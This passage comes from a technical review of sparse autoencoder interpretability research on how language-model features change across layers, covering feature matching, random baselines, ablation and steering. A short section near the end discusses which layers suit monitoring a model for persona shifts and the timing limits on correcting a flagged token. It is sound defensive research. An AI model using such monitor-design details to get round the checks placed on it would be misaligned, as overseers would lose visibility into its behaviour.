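An SAE has no such target, so the researchers had to look for features that matched the board. They trained SAEs from ten random starting points and took from each the 50 features that best predicted the state of a tile. At layer 1, these features mostly concerned corners and edges. At layers 2 and 4, central tiles became prominent too. Because central tiles flip often, the researchers suggest that the model represents the board's fixed shape first and the changing pieces later.

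That reading goes somewhat beyond the data. A feature for a central tile doesn't necessarily track change, and the edges remained prominent at layers 2 and 4. Layer 4 is also only halfway through the model, so "later" here doesn't mean the final layers.

Du and colleagues also tested whether features track stable tiles, which no later move can flip. Using 104,000 board positions, they counted how many tiles each feature could classify well as stable or unstable. Their published counts for the 20 leading features add up to 8 at layer 1, 45 to 47 at each of layers 2 to 4, and 6 at layer 8. With a second random seed, the counts are again highest at layers 2 to 4, at more than 30 per layer, compared with fewer than 20 at layers 1 and 8.

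Stability, the more complex property, peaks in the first half of the model and then declines, which isn't what one would expect if features simply became more abstract with depth. But the researchers acknowledge that the features may respond to arrangements of corners and edges instead of stability, which would be a simpler property. Every tile in the published lists of best-scoring features is on the edge of the board.

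OthelloGPT shows that the content of features can change with depth, but it is weak evidence about the order of changes in a language model because it is a small model trained on random moves in a game with simple rules.

### Matching features by direction

A feature in a late layer could be new, or the residual stream could have carried it forward from an earlier layer. To tell which, researchers have to match features between separately trained SAEs.

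Laptev and colleagues compare decoder directions. For a feature with direction f, they look through the directions d₁, d₂, … of another SAE and take the best match:

s = maxₖ (f · dₖ)

All directions have length 1, so s is a cosine similarity. Suppose the dog feature from the toy case has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) at one layer, and the SAE at the previous layer has directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The dog feature's similarities to these are 0 and 0.96, so the second direction is its likely predecessor. The method can be run without any text because it uses only the SAE weights.

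A feature can be compared with three possible sources: the residual stream at the previous layer, the output of the attention step and the output of the MLP. A feature that closely matches only the previous layer was probably carried over, while one that closely matches only the MLP output is probably new. Repeating the comparison from layer to layer produces a "feature flow graph", which traces a feature back through the model.

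Laptev and colleagues tested whether features with similar directions are also active on the same text. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets and recorded the active features at five tokens per sample in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model. Similarity in direction was clearly related to shared activity. For example, they compared features with an active match only in the MLP to features with active matches in both the MLP and attention. The two groups differed in similarity to the attention features in every statistical test, and in similarity to the previous layer in 67% of tests.

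The origins of features changed with depth. In layers 0 to 5, many active features had no active match anywhere or only one in the previous layer. The mix of origins was fairly steady in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16, a growing share of features came from the previous layer, and after layer 18, about 69% of the way through the model, fewer seemed to originate in the MLP. By this measure, most new features therefore appear before the final third of the model.

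The researchers also removed predecessors at layers 6, 12 and 18 to see whether the later feature would switch off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. This shows that the graphs capture some causal links, not just similarity between directions.

### Matching features by when they fire

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) instead matched features by the correlation between their activations. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, with an SAE of 24,576 features at each layer, and calculated the correlation for every pair of features in adjacent layers. They counted a feature as passing through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95.

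Many features passed through from one layer to the next, but more than half had no match in the next or previous layer, and in the later layers the share rose to 80%. This seems to contradict the result for Gemma 2 2B, where late features mostly came from the previous layer. The difference is probably partly due to how the two studies counted features. Laptev and colleagues counted a feature each time it was active at a sampled token, so common features carried more weight, and the matched feature only had to be active at the same token. Balcells and colleagues counted every feature once and required its activity to match closely across all the text. A model could easily have a few common features that persist and many rare ones that don't.

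A feature with no match in the next layer's SAE may have vanished from the model, or that SAE may have failed to learn it. If the SAE missed it, the feature should appear in the part of that layer's vector that the SAE couldn't rebuild. Balcells and colleagues looked there and found no sign of the missing features. They think these features may have split or merged with others.

Some new features looked like combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia resembled a logical AND of two layer 1 features, one for the Baltic region and the other for place names, especially Estonian ones. Each was active at least 99.9% of the time when the Estonia feature was. Other features resembled a logical OR, in that either of two earlier features was enough to predict them. For a layer 1 feature for "Life", the two were a feature for organizations with "Life" in their names and one for terms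 such as "Half-Life".

Other features became more specialised. At layer 2, one feature responded to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related feature at layer 4 responded to evidence in court. This is the study's best support for the usual claim, because the later feature takes more context into account. These relationships are correlations, though, and when the researchers removed features to test for causal effects, a high correlation only weakly predicted the effect.

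One of their examples also shows how labels can make a feature appear to change. The table follows one feature through the first six layers, with labels that GPT-3.5 wrote from the text that activated the feature most.

| Layer | Correlation with next layer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | Terms related to panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 0.99 | Phrases related to intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 0.99 | Instances of the word "panic" |
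| 3 | 0.99 | Words related to fear or distress |
| 4 | 0.98 | Words related to urgency or crisis |
| 5 | 0.96 | Words related to the concept of panic |

The activations barely changed between layers 2 and 4, so the difference in their labels comes almost entirely from the labelling process. Someone who saw only the labels might conclude that the model had moved from recognising a word to representing an idea, so any comparison of labels across layers needs to check the activations too. GPT-2 Small is old and small, and its exact proportions may not apply to current models, but the labelling problem doesn't depend on model size.

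### One autoencoder for every layer

Training a single SAE on all layers removes the need for matching. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They treated the vector from each layer as a separate training example, so one list of latents served the whole model. They studied mostly Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but also GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

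Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. At any one token, though, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information.

They measured this by treating a latent's activity as a distribution over layers. If latent j has activation hⱼ(ℓ) at layer ℓ for some token, the share of its activity at that layer is

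P(ℓ) = hⱼ(ℓ) / Σ hⱼ(ℓ′)

where the sum runs over all layers ℓ′. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out.

Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another. The variance of its active layer is 0 for each token but 9 for the two tokens together. Now suppose the latent is equally active at every layer from 3 to 11, for every token. The variance is then about 6.7, both for each token and overall. The single-token variance is therefore 0% of the overall variance in the first case and 100% in the second.

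In the real models, it was around 1% to 10%, much closer to the first case. Over many tokens, a typical latent's spread across layers was large, at 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together. A latent may therefore have a fairly precise layer at each token, but that layer changes from token to token.

Attention is a plausible explanation, because it may copy information to one token several layers after that information was available at another. Lawson and colleagues similarly note that attention can change what a token's vector represents from layer to layer, and that the early layers mostly encode the token itself and its position.

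This doesn't explain why a latent switches off again. One reason may be that the direction for a concept drifts with depth, so a different latent takes over. The researchers tested this with the tuned lens, which translates each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. Activity at a single token then spread over more layers, but the overall pattern remained. Competition between latents may also contribute, because the main SAEs kept only the 32 strongest latents for each vector. A latent could drop out when a later layer added something stronger, even if the information it represents was still there.

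The evidence is also weaker for the more recent models. The SAEs left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 8% to 11% in the Pythia models.

Still, the result makes it more plausible that the Concept features that became common at the newline before the reply in the Gemma-3 study are active in shallower layers at other tokens.

### Features for form in late layers

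*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an exploratory forum post, found no decline in features for form near the final layers. Such a decline would be expected if layers moved steadily from form to meaning. The post extends a series on GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The author wrote the same content in different forms, such as mathematical symbols, words or prose. The 688 texts fall into seven categories, including Python code and non-English text.

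The author then looked for "specialist" features, which respond much more strongly to one kind of text than to others. If these features tracked meaning, different versions of the same content should share them. The author measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of features that two versions share divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma. For example, two versions that shared three of the 20 specialists found in either would score 0.15. The versions shared no specialists in about a third of the comparisons.

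By contrast, texts clustered by topic when compared on their full set of feature activations. In GPT-2 Small, texts on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.503, compared with 0.137 for texts on different topics. For Gemma, the post gives 0.825 and 0.695 in its summary table but 0.93 and 0.80 in the text. Both pairs support clustering by topic, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact values.

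The most selective features mostly follow the form of a text, while the combined activity of all features reflects its topic. Studies that choose features by how well they distinguish one kind of text may therefore give a skewed picture of the layer.

The post is weaker evidence about depth. It covers layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 Small and layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of Gemma, so it has no early layers for comparison. Low overlap between versions also doesn't prove that a feature responds to form alone, since it could respond to a combination of form and topic, such as equations about fractions. In Gemma, topic clusters emerged only at layer 41, the last one. Other studies find features for subject matter much earlier, so this measure may not be very sensitive to them.

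Still, it makes sense that features for form persist, because a model needs information about language and notation at the last layer to choose the next token in the right ones. Structural features also remained common at all three depths in the Gemma-3 study. Deeper layers seem to add features for meaning without losing those for form.

### What random baselines can explain

A label is informative about a layer only if the SAE has found something the model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs do this.

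The first test used artificial data built from known directions. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 possible directions, some much more common than others. SAEs of four designs explained 71% of the variance. But three of the designs, including the JumpReLU type used in the Gemma study, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a layer's activations fairly well while missing most of the rarer features.

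The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. The "frozen decoder" version kept its random feature directions, and the "frozen encoder" version kept the random weights that determine when a feature fires. The "soft-frozen decoder" version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The main tests used layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. The table compares the main scores of these baselines with those of ordinary SAEs.

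| Test | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a feature fires from its label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the label test, the most relevant one here, a language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used that description to guess which texts activated the feature. Random guessing would score 0.5. The baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs, so a clear and accurate label doesn't show that training has found one of the model's own features.

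However, the strongest baseline, the soft-frozen SAE, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE could learn a great deal. When the directions were completely random, the explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

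Even a random direction responds to whatever the layer contains, so if labels change with depth, the model's activations have probably changed too. But the labels can't establish that the model uses those particular directions as separate units. The number of features with some kind of label also depends partly on the SAE. Training the same baselines at an early, a middle and a late layer, then comparing the labels, would show how much of the usual pattern appears without learned features.

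The Gemma-3 study is partly protected against this problem because it classified features by their effects and compared them with random directions. At the two deeper layers, the random directions produced far fewer Tone and Concept effects than the features did.

An even stricter control uses an untrained language model with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues whose title gives its conclusion: *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. This is possible because even an untrained transformer gives each token its own starting vector, from which an SAE can learn to recognise the token. A feature for a particular word may therefore reveal more about the text than about anything the model has learned.

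That possibility matters most for the part of the usual claim about early layers, because one would expect to find features for words there with or without training. Features that depend on a longer context, such as those for reasoning strategies, are harder to explain this way, though the same control would be worth running on them.

### Width, splitting and absorption

The size of the SAE's dictionary also affects what a layer appears to contain. A narrow SAE might have one feature for animals, whereas a wider one might split it into features for dogs, birds and farm animals. A researcher would then count three Concept features instead of one, even though the model is the same. If splitting is more common at deeper layers, the number of Concept features will rise with depth even if the number of underlying concepts doesn't.

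Feature absorption has the opposite effect on general features. Suppose a model represents the word "dog" with one direction for words that begin with "d" and another for dogs. An SAE could use a feature for each. But training penalises every active feature, so the SAE incurs a smaller penalty if it adds the first-letter direction to the dog feature and leaves the first-letter feature inactive. The first-letter feature then fires on "door" and "dark" but not on "dog". Korznikov and colleagues list absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption*, among the ways SAEs can learn corrupted features.

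A label can't reveal absorption, because a feature labeled "dog" looks like a feature for meaning even if it also carries information about spelling. This makes the layer seem to have less to do with word form than it does. Absorption can also affect studies that filter features by how often they fire. A general feature that often fails to fire because of absorption could fall below the Gemma study's 40% threshold, while the features that absorbed it are each too rare to pass.

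Using the same SAE settings at every layer doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because layers may need different numbers of features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) found early evidence of this in four small, older BERT-type models, which predict missing words instead of the next one. The models' activations were sparsest in the first and last layers, so middle-layer vectors took more features to describe. If the same holds in current models, SAEs trained to use the same number of active features at every layer will leave out more in the middle layers than in the first and last.

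The choice of method can matter more than width. Shi and colleagues applied several designs to the same Llama model and counted the features that passed their interpretability filter. Two older designs yielded just over 1,000 features, a standard TopK SAE more than 3,000, and their own design more than 4,000. A crosscoder, which encodes all layers jointly, yielded about 200, though they suspect that their activation threshold suited it badly. Choosing layers at random sometimes produced more features than using their trained router. Because counts vary this much with the method, the absolute number of features at a layer is weak evidence about the model.

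Comparisons between layers are more reliable if they hold across different SAE settings. McDougall and colleagues' SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 come in a narrow and a wide version, so researchers could sort the features at both widths by how much context they need. If the wide SAEs had many more features for specific subjects in late layers but the narrow ones did not, feature splitting would be the likely cause. A similar increase at both widths would be much better evidence that the model itself represents more subject matter in its later layers.

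## How a feature's depth changes its effect on the output

A feature that responds to a subject doesn't necessarily bring that subject into the text, so a label based on the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to its effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) illustrates this with two features of Gemma 2. A feature at layer 8 was most active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if it had just read "primary". A feature at layer 22 led the model to describe a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, although forms of the word "hair" were not what activated it.

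### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues call the "primary" feature an input feature because it tracks words in the prompt, and the "hair" feature an output feature because it changes the words the model produces. They score each role separately, but both scores start from a list L of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's direction.

The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature:

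S_in = (top activating tokens that are in L) / (all top activating tokens)

For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They find the token from L that ranks highest in the model's prediction and compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the amplification minus P without it.

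Suppose that amplifying a feature raises the probability of "hair" as the next word from almost 0 to 0.8. The output score is then about 0.8. The token's rank hardly affects the score, because any token with a probability of at least 0.01 must be among the top 100 in a vocabulary of 250,000. The real "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, while the "primary" feature has an output score of 0.000005 and an input score of 0.82.

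The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both.

A feature with a low output score can still affect the output, because the score only detects a push towards particular tokens. For example, the layer 9 features that bring the Assistant into a roleplay change the whole reply, but they would probably score near zero because they have no obvious words to promote.

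A few features score high on both measures, and these tend to behave like input features when amplified. The top tokens for one layer 18 feature are forms of "contact", but amplifying it filled the text with "lenses", which often follows "contact".

### The words a feature reads and writes

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for these roles in the weights alone, without running any text. The researchers compare a feature's encoder weights with the embedding, the matrix that gives each token its starting vector, and its decoder direction with the unembedding:

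input side = w_enc W_Eᵀ

output side = Norm(w_dec) W_U

Each line produces one score per token. The first shows which tokens should activate the feature, and the second shows which tokens the feature should make more likely.

A feature counts as "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings (such as "http" and "HTTPS") and similar embeddings, and the scores of its top 100 are concentrated on a few tokens. For the output side, the researchers set each threshold at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, then used the same thresholds in every layer. Other thresholds change the number of semantic features but not the main patterns across depth.

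Llama-3.1-8B is the model with separate input and output phases. Many features are semantic on the input side in the first layers, but almost none are after the first third of the model. The share of features that are semantic on the output side starts near zero and rises to more than half at the last layer. The two shares cross at layer 11 of 32, where both are below 1%.

In the two Gemma 2 models, by contrast, semantic features are common in early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end, forming a roughly symmetric U-shape. This happens because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early feature that detects "cold" and a late feature that predicts "cold" can look alike in this test. Arad and colleagues' scores, which depend on running text through the model, do distinguish them.

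This also affects how far Arad and colleagues' profile applies to other models. Their input score uses the output-side list even for early features, which works in Gemma 2 because its embedding and unembedding matrices are the same. In Llama, an early feature could track a word perfectly and still have a low input score. Repeating the test there would require building the list from the embedding.

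"Semantic" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. A non-semantic feature lacks a readable word list, but it may still have a meaning. For example, a feature for a childlike tone or for being an AI might fail all three tests because it favours no single group of similar words.

### Features that direct attention

Non-semantic features may still affect how information moves between tokens. In an attention step, each token has a query, which represents what it is looking for, and a key, which represents what it offers to others. A high match between a query and a key lets information flow from one token to the other. Liu and Deng calculate how each feature would change the queries and keys in the next layer. For features i and j, the raw attention score is

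s = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where qᵢ is feature i's contribution to the query, kⱼ is feature j's contribution to the key and d is the number of dimensions. They then add up each feature's ten highest scores in every attention head.

In most layers of both Gemma 2 models, non-semantic features have more of this attention weight on average than semantic ones and are much more common among the features with the highest totals, but the two groups overlap a great deal. The same is true of Llama's output phase, but in its input phase semantic features can have the higher weights. Liu and Deng suggest that attention is also used to recognise words and pass them on.

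These totals are only indirect evidence of influence. Attention depends on how a score compares with the other scores, so a group of features with generally higher scores doesn't necessarily redirect more attention.

The researchers have better evidence for individual "specialists", features they chose without regard to whether they were semantic. One kind directs over 95% of its simulated attention to ten other features in at least one head. The other kind attracts strong attention from several features. Both occur at every depth in all three models. Removing a specialist of the first kind changed the attention it was expected to control by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature did. For the second kind, the median was 9 to 37 times as much.

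Features without readable content may therefore contribute to the model's computation at every depth. They plausibly explain why, in the middle layers of Gemma 2, Arad and colleagues' two scores are both low and Liu and Deng's attention scores are highest. Testing this directly would require removing many non-semantic specialists at once and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

Features of this kind have a different effect in each context, as do the pointer-like features that copy whatever a prompt supplies, so the Gemma-3 persona study could easily have missed them. Any that passed the judge might be in the Indistinct class.

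The number of specialists in Gemma 2 also rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Researchers who sample only a few layers could mistake a pattern like this for a trend with depth.

### Removing features tied to one word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, test what a model loses when a feature is removed. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models and chose those tied to a single word, because it is clear which word each one should affect.

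They identify these features in two ways. The first uses the 20 tokens that activate a feature most. The strongest activation must exceed the second by at least 30%, measured as

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. At least 60% of the 20 tokens must be forms of the same word, and the token must be a complete word. If the top activations are 10 and 6 and 14 of the tokens are forms of "triangle", the gap is 0.4 and the share is 70%, so the feature qualifies. In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 features found this way are in the first layer. In Gemma-2-2B, single-token features are spread over many layers.

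This method finds almost nothing in the SAEs for Llama, so the removal experiments use a second method. It compares each feature's direction with the embedding of every token and selects features that match one token much better than any other. The cutoff admits at most 1% of a layer's features, so the number selected is a poor measure of how common such features are.

To remove feature i, the researchers subtract its contribution from the residual stream a and measure the change in the model's score for the feature's token t:

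a′ = a − fᵢ wᵢ

Δlogit = z(t) after removal − z(t) before removal

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, wᵢ is its direction and z(t) is the score before the model converts it into a probability. The change was averaged over every place the feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text. For comparison, random features with similar activations were removed.

Removing single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than removing random features in 178 of 208 layer tests, which covered seven combinations of model and SAE. Of the other 30 tests, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model tested. Some of the damage comes from removing any direction close to a word's embedding. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single-token features lowered the score by 1.9 on average, and removing the other features most closely aligned with the embedding lowered it by 1.3. But removing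 single-token features did significantly more damage in eight of the nine layers compared this way.

### Early and late damage

The table compares the effects of removing features in the first and last quarters of each model's layers. "Later disturbance" is the total effect on the word in logit-lens readings of later layers.

| Model and SAE | Δlogit, early | Δlogit, late | Late ÷ early | Later disturbance, early | Later disturbance, late | Early ÷ late |
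|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 30 | 64,000 | 4,000 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 13 | 29,000 | 4,000 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 3 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 | 400 | 100 | 4 |

In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature from a late layer does 13 to 30 times more direct damage than removing one from an early layer. In Gemma-3-1B, it does only 3 to 4 times more. In Gemma-2-9B, the layer-by-layer figures give a ratio of about 6 between the last ten layers and the first ten. Even the late effects are modest. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 0.262 in a word's score lowers its odds by about 23%, compared with 2% for a drop of 0.020.

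Removing an early feature disturbs later layers 4 to 16 times more in total than removing a late one. Cho and colleagues conclude that the effects of early features spread through the network, while late features shape the output directly. However, a feature in the first quarter of these models has roughly six to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total is a sum over later layers, the extra layers alone could produce most of the ratios in the table. Dividing each total by the number of remaining layers would show whether an early removal does more damage at each later layer.

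In Llama-3.1-8B, direct damage is greatest at layer 1 (−1.83) and shrinks to −0.11 by layer 30. The selection method may be responsible. It selects features that match the embedding, but Llama uses a different matrix to produce its output, so the method could miss features that predict words. The number of selected features falls from 328 at layer 1 to one at the last layer, as one would expect if the method mostly finds input features.

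Liu and Deng's results support this explanation. They chose features of the same model by their match with the unembedding, then removed each one on the text that activated it most. The median change in the token's score rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30. In Gemma-2-9B, it stayed between 0.8 and 1.4 from layer 5 to layer 25, then climbed to 7.1 at layer 40. For features chosen this way, the direct effect on words therefore seems to grow towards the end of both models.

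### How much depends on the SAE

The damage also varies with the SAE family. Cho and colleagues used GemmaScope SAEs, LlamaScope SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs from independent developers. BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed average number of features active per token across a batch.

The researchers counted a word as "recovered" if its logit-lens rank after the removal was no more than twice its rank at the same layer before the removal. A word that started in 40th place, for example, had recovered if it was still in 80th place or better. The two LlamaScope models, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, had recovery rates of 98% and 96%. In Gemma 2, the rates were 62% to 71%.

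Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, meaning that other features at the same layer carry the same information. They describe this as a contrast between SAE families on the same base model, but they tested LlamaScope only on the two Llama-type models, so the difference could come from the models. The measure may also make Llama's features look redundant, because at many of Llama's layers the logit lens may not show the word clearly even before a feature is removed, and the removal then can't lower the word's rank by much. Llama's features also don't look redundant in the final output, where removing one lowered the word's score by a median of 0.37, compared with 0.002 for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B.

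The comparisons within the Gemma models are better evidence that the SAE matters. For 627 pairs of features tied to the same word at the same layer, BatchTopK features disturbed later layers nearly twice as much as GemmaScope ones. They also lowered the word's rank further, by 278 places on average compared with 196.

To test whether the rule for activating features caused this, the researchers compared two SAEs from the same developers at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. One used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features at each token, and the other used JumpReLU, the rule in GemmaScope. This time the JumpReLU features caused the larger average fall, 311 places against 200 for TopK. The researchers therefore attribute the difference between families to other parts of the training recipe. But the average drop in score was larger for TopK (0.15) than for JumpReLU (0.04), though the researchers did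 not match these averages by word. The apparent reversal may depend on whether one measures ranks or scores.

Although GemmaScope and the independent JumpReLU SAE use the same activation rule on the same layer of the same model, removing a feature did about 1.4-fold damage in one and fourfold in the other. The number of active features also matters. The average drop in score shrank from 0.152 when TopK SAEs kept 25 features at each token to 0.036 when they kept 100.

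Depth profiles also depend on the choice of SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between depth and direct damage was 0.97 with BatchTopK and 0.70 with GemmaScope. The two SAE families agreed on how many later layers a feature disturbs for 93% of pairs tied to code or mathematics, but for only 29% of pairs tied to function words such as "the". So when two studies find the same kind of feature at different depths in Gemma and Llama, differences between their SAEs could explain part of the gap.

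### What steering misses near the end

Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of Gemma-3-4B-IT, at a relative depth of 85%, because only five layers came after it and steering there had little effect. That weak effect seems to conflict with the finding that late features affect the next word most directly.

The two results are compatible because they concern different effects. The persona study looked for changes that a judge could recognise across whole replies, such as a new tone or subject. A late feature that favours "hair" changes the text only where that word could fit. Steering at layer 29 also alters the prompt's tokens after most attention steps have already run.

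A catalogue that identifies features by steering will therefore undercount those in late layers. The problem probably affects layer 22 as well as layer 29. Random directions passed the judge less often in deeper layers, so the same test was harder to pass there. On the axis between the Assistant and the personas, only one layer 22 feature kept a measurable effect, about a quarter as strong as the typical effect from layer 17.

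This bias can't explain why Concept features become more common with depth, since it should reduce their number at layer 22. But it could help explain why Assistant-inducing features become rarer and narrower. Only 11 layers follow layer 22, so a feature there might represent the Assistant's whole identity and still change only a few phrases when researchers amplify it.

Adjusting the steering strength at each layer until the average change in the model's next-word probabilities is the same across layers could reduce the bias. Comparing which speakers activate a feature requires no steering, so the researchers could also extend that comparison to layer 29.

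### Choosing a layer to steer

Researchers often choose a layer by convention. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, steer traits such as extraversion at layer 19 of a Llama-based DeepSeek model. They cite a "sweet spot" at 60% to 70% of a model's depth, but a public SAE for layer 19 was also available. Their evidence for the range is thin, since one of the two studies they cite, on Claude 3 Sonnet, trained its SAEs on a single middle layer. The model also has 32 layers, not the 30 they count, so layer 19 is at 59% of its depth, just below the range.

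The choice of feature seems to matter more than the choice of layer. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for features from all layers and about 0.8 for features from later layers. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test favours selecting features by output score, because the score uses the same list of tokens.

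AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. It combines scores for whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table gives results for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 (48%) | Layer 31 (74%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
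| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published results. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Layer 20, the middle layer, scored lower than layer 31 without the filter but higher with it. This may be because middle layers contain fewer features that work for steering, but those features work well. Prompting the model was still about twice as effective as the best SAE result.

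The last third of the model is a good place to start looking for features that add a particular word or topic, but features from the middle are worth testing too. Testing them with the output score takes little compute, because it needs only one run of the model per feature. The score is less useful for features that change who speaks or what kind of text the model writes, because those changes have no fixed word list. Early and middle layers are a better starting point for these features, which are better tested on whole replies.

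*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features that correlate best with a behaviour isn't enough either. Features close in direction to a probe for the behaviour steered about equally well, so the paper suggests adding these neighbours, which may be fragments of one split feature. A feature's effect also depends on the SAE, so Cho and colleagues recommend repeating removal tests after any switch to another SAE family.

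### Choosing a layer to monitor

None of these studies tests which layer is best for monitoring, so any advice on this is an inference from their steering results. Monitoring and steering have different requirements, because a feature can be a good detector without affecting the output. The "primary" feature, for example, is useless for steering but reliably indicates that the word has occurred.

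Early input features are good for detecting what is in a prompt, although a text search can find individual words with less computation. Late output features are better for predicting the next few words. A monitor for a broader change, such as a change of persona, probably needs features from several layers, including the middle ones, where both of Arad and colleagues' scores are low. Developers would have to choose these features by testing them on labelled conversations, since neither score would identify them.

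If the monitor is supposed to trigger a correction, a system that detects a problem at layer 22 can't go back and steer at layer 9 in the same run, because the model has already computed layer 9 for that token. It must either run the token again or wait for the next one. Correcting the token in a single run requires steering at layer 22 or later, where steering has less effect on the reply.

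## Whether layers can be read as functional stages

The feature counts in Gemma-3-4B-IT suggest that the model first determines who will speak and later adds tone and subject matter. Layers 9 and 17 could then belong to different functional stages, which are groups of consecutive layers that each do a kind of work other layers don't. Researchers have looked for such stages in the processing of ordinary text by deleting layers, swapping them and copying activations from one run to another. They have good evidence that some work happens mostly at certain depths, but much less evidence that layers divide into separate stages.

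### The four-stage hypothesis

The best-known scheme comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, which divides next-word prediction into four stages.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join the pieces of split words and names | Models fail without the first layer, and early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes find more information, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next word |
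| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next words | "Prediction neurons", which raise the scores of certain tokens, appear about halfway through |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away leftover features and adjust confidence | "Suppression neurons", which lower scores, outnumber prediction neurons |

The researchers tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text. They either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Changes away from the ends of the network left the models with 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. Swaps did less harm than deletions, and models with more layers were less affected. But deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in Pythia, but not in GPT-2.

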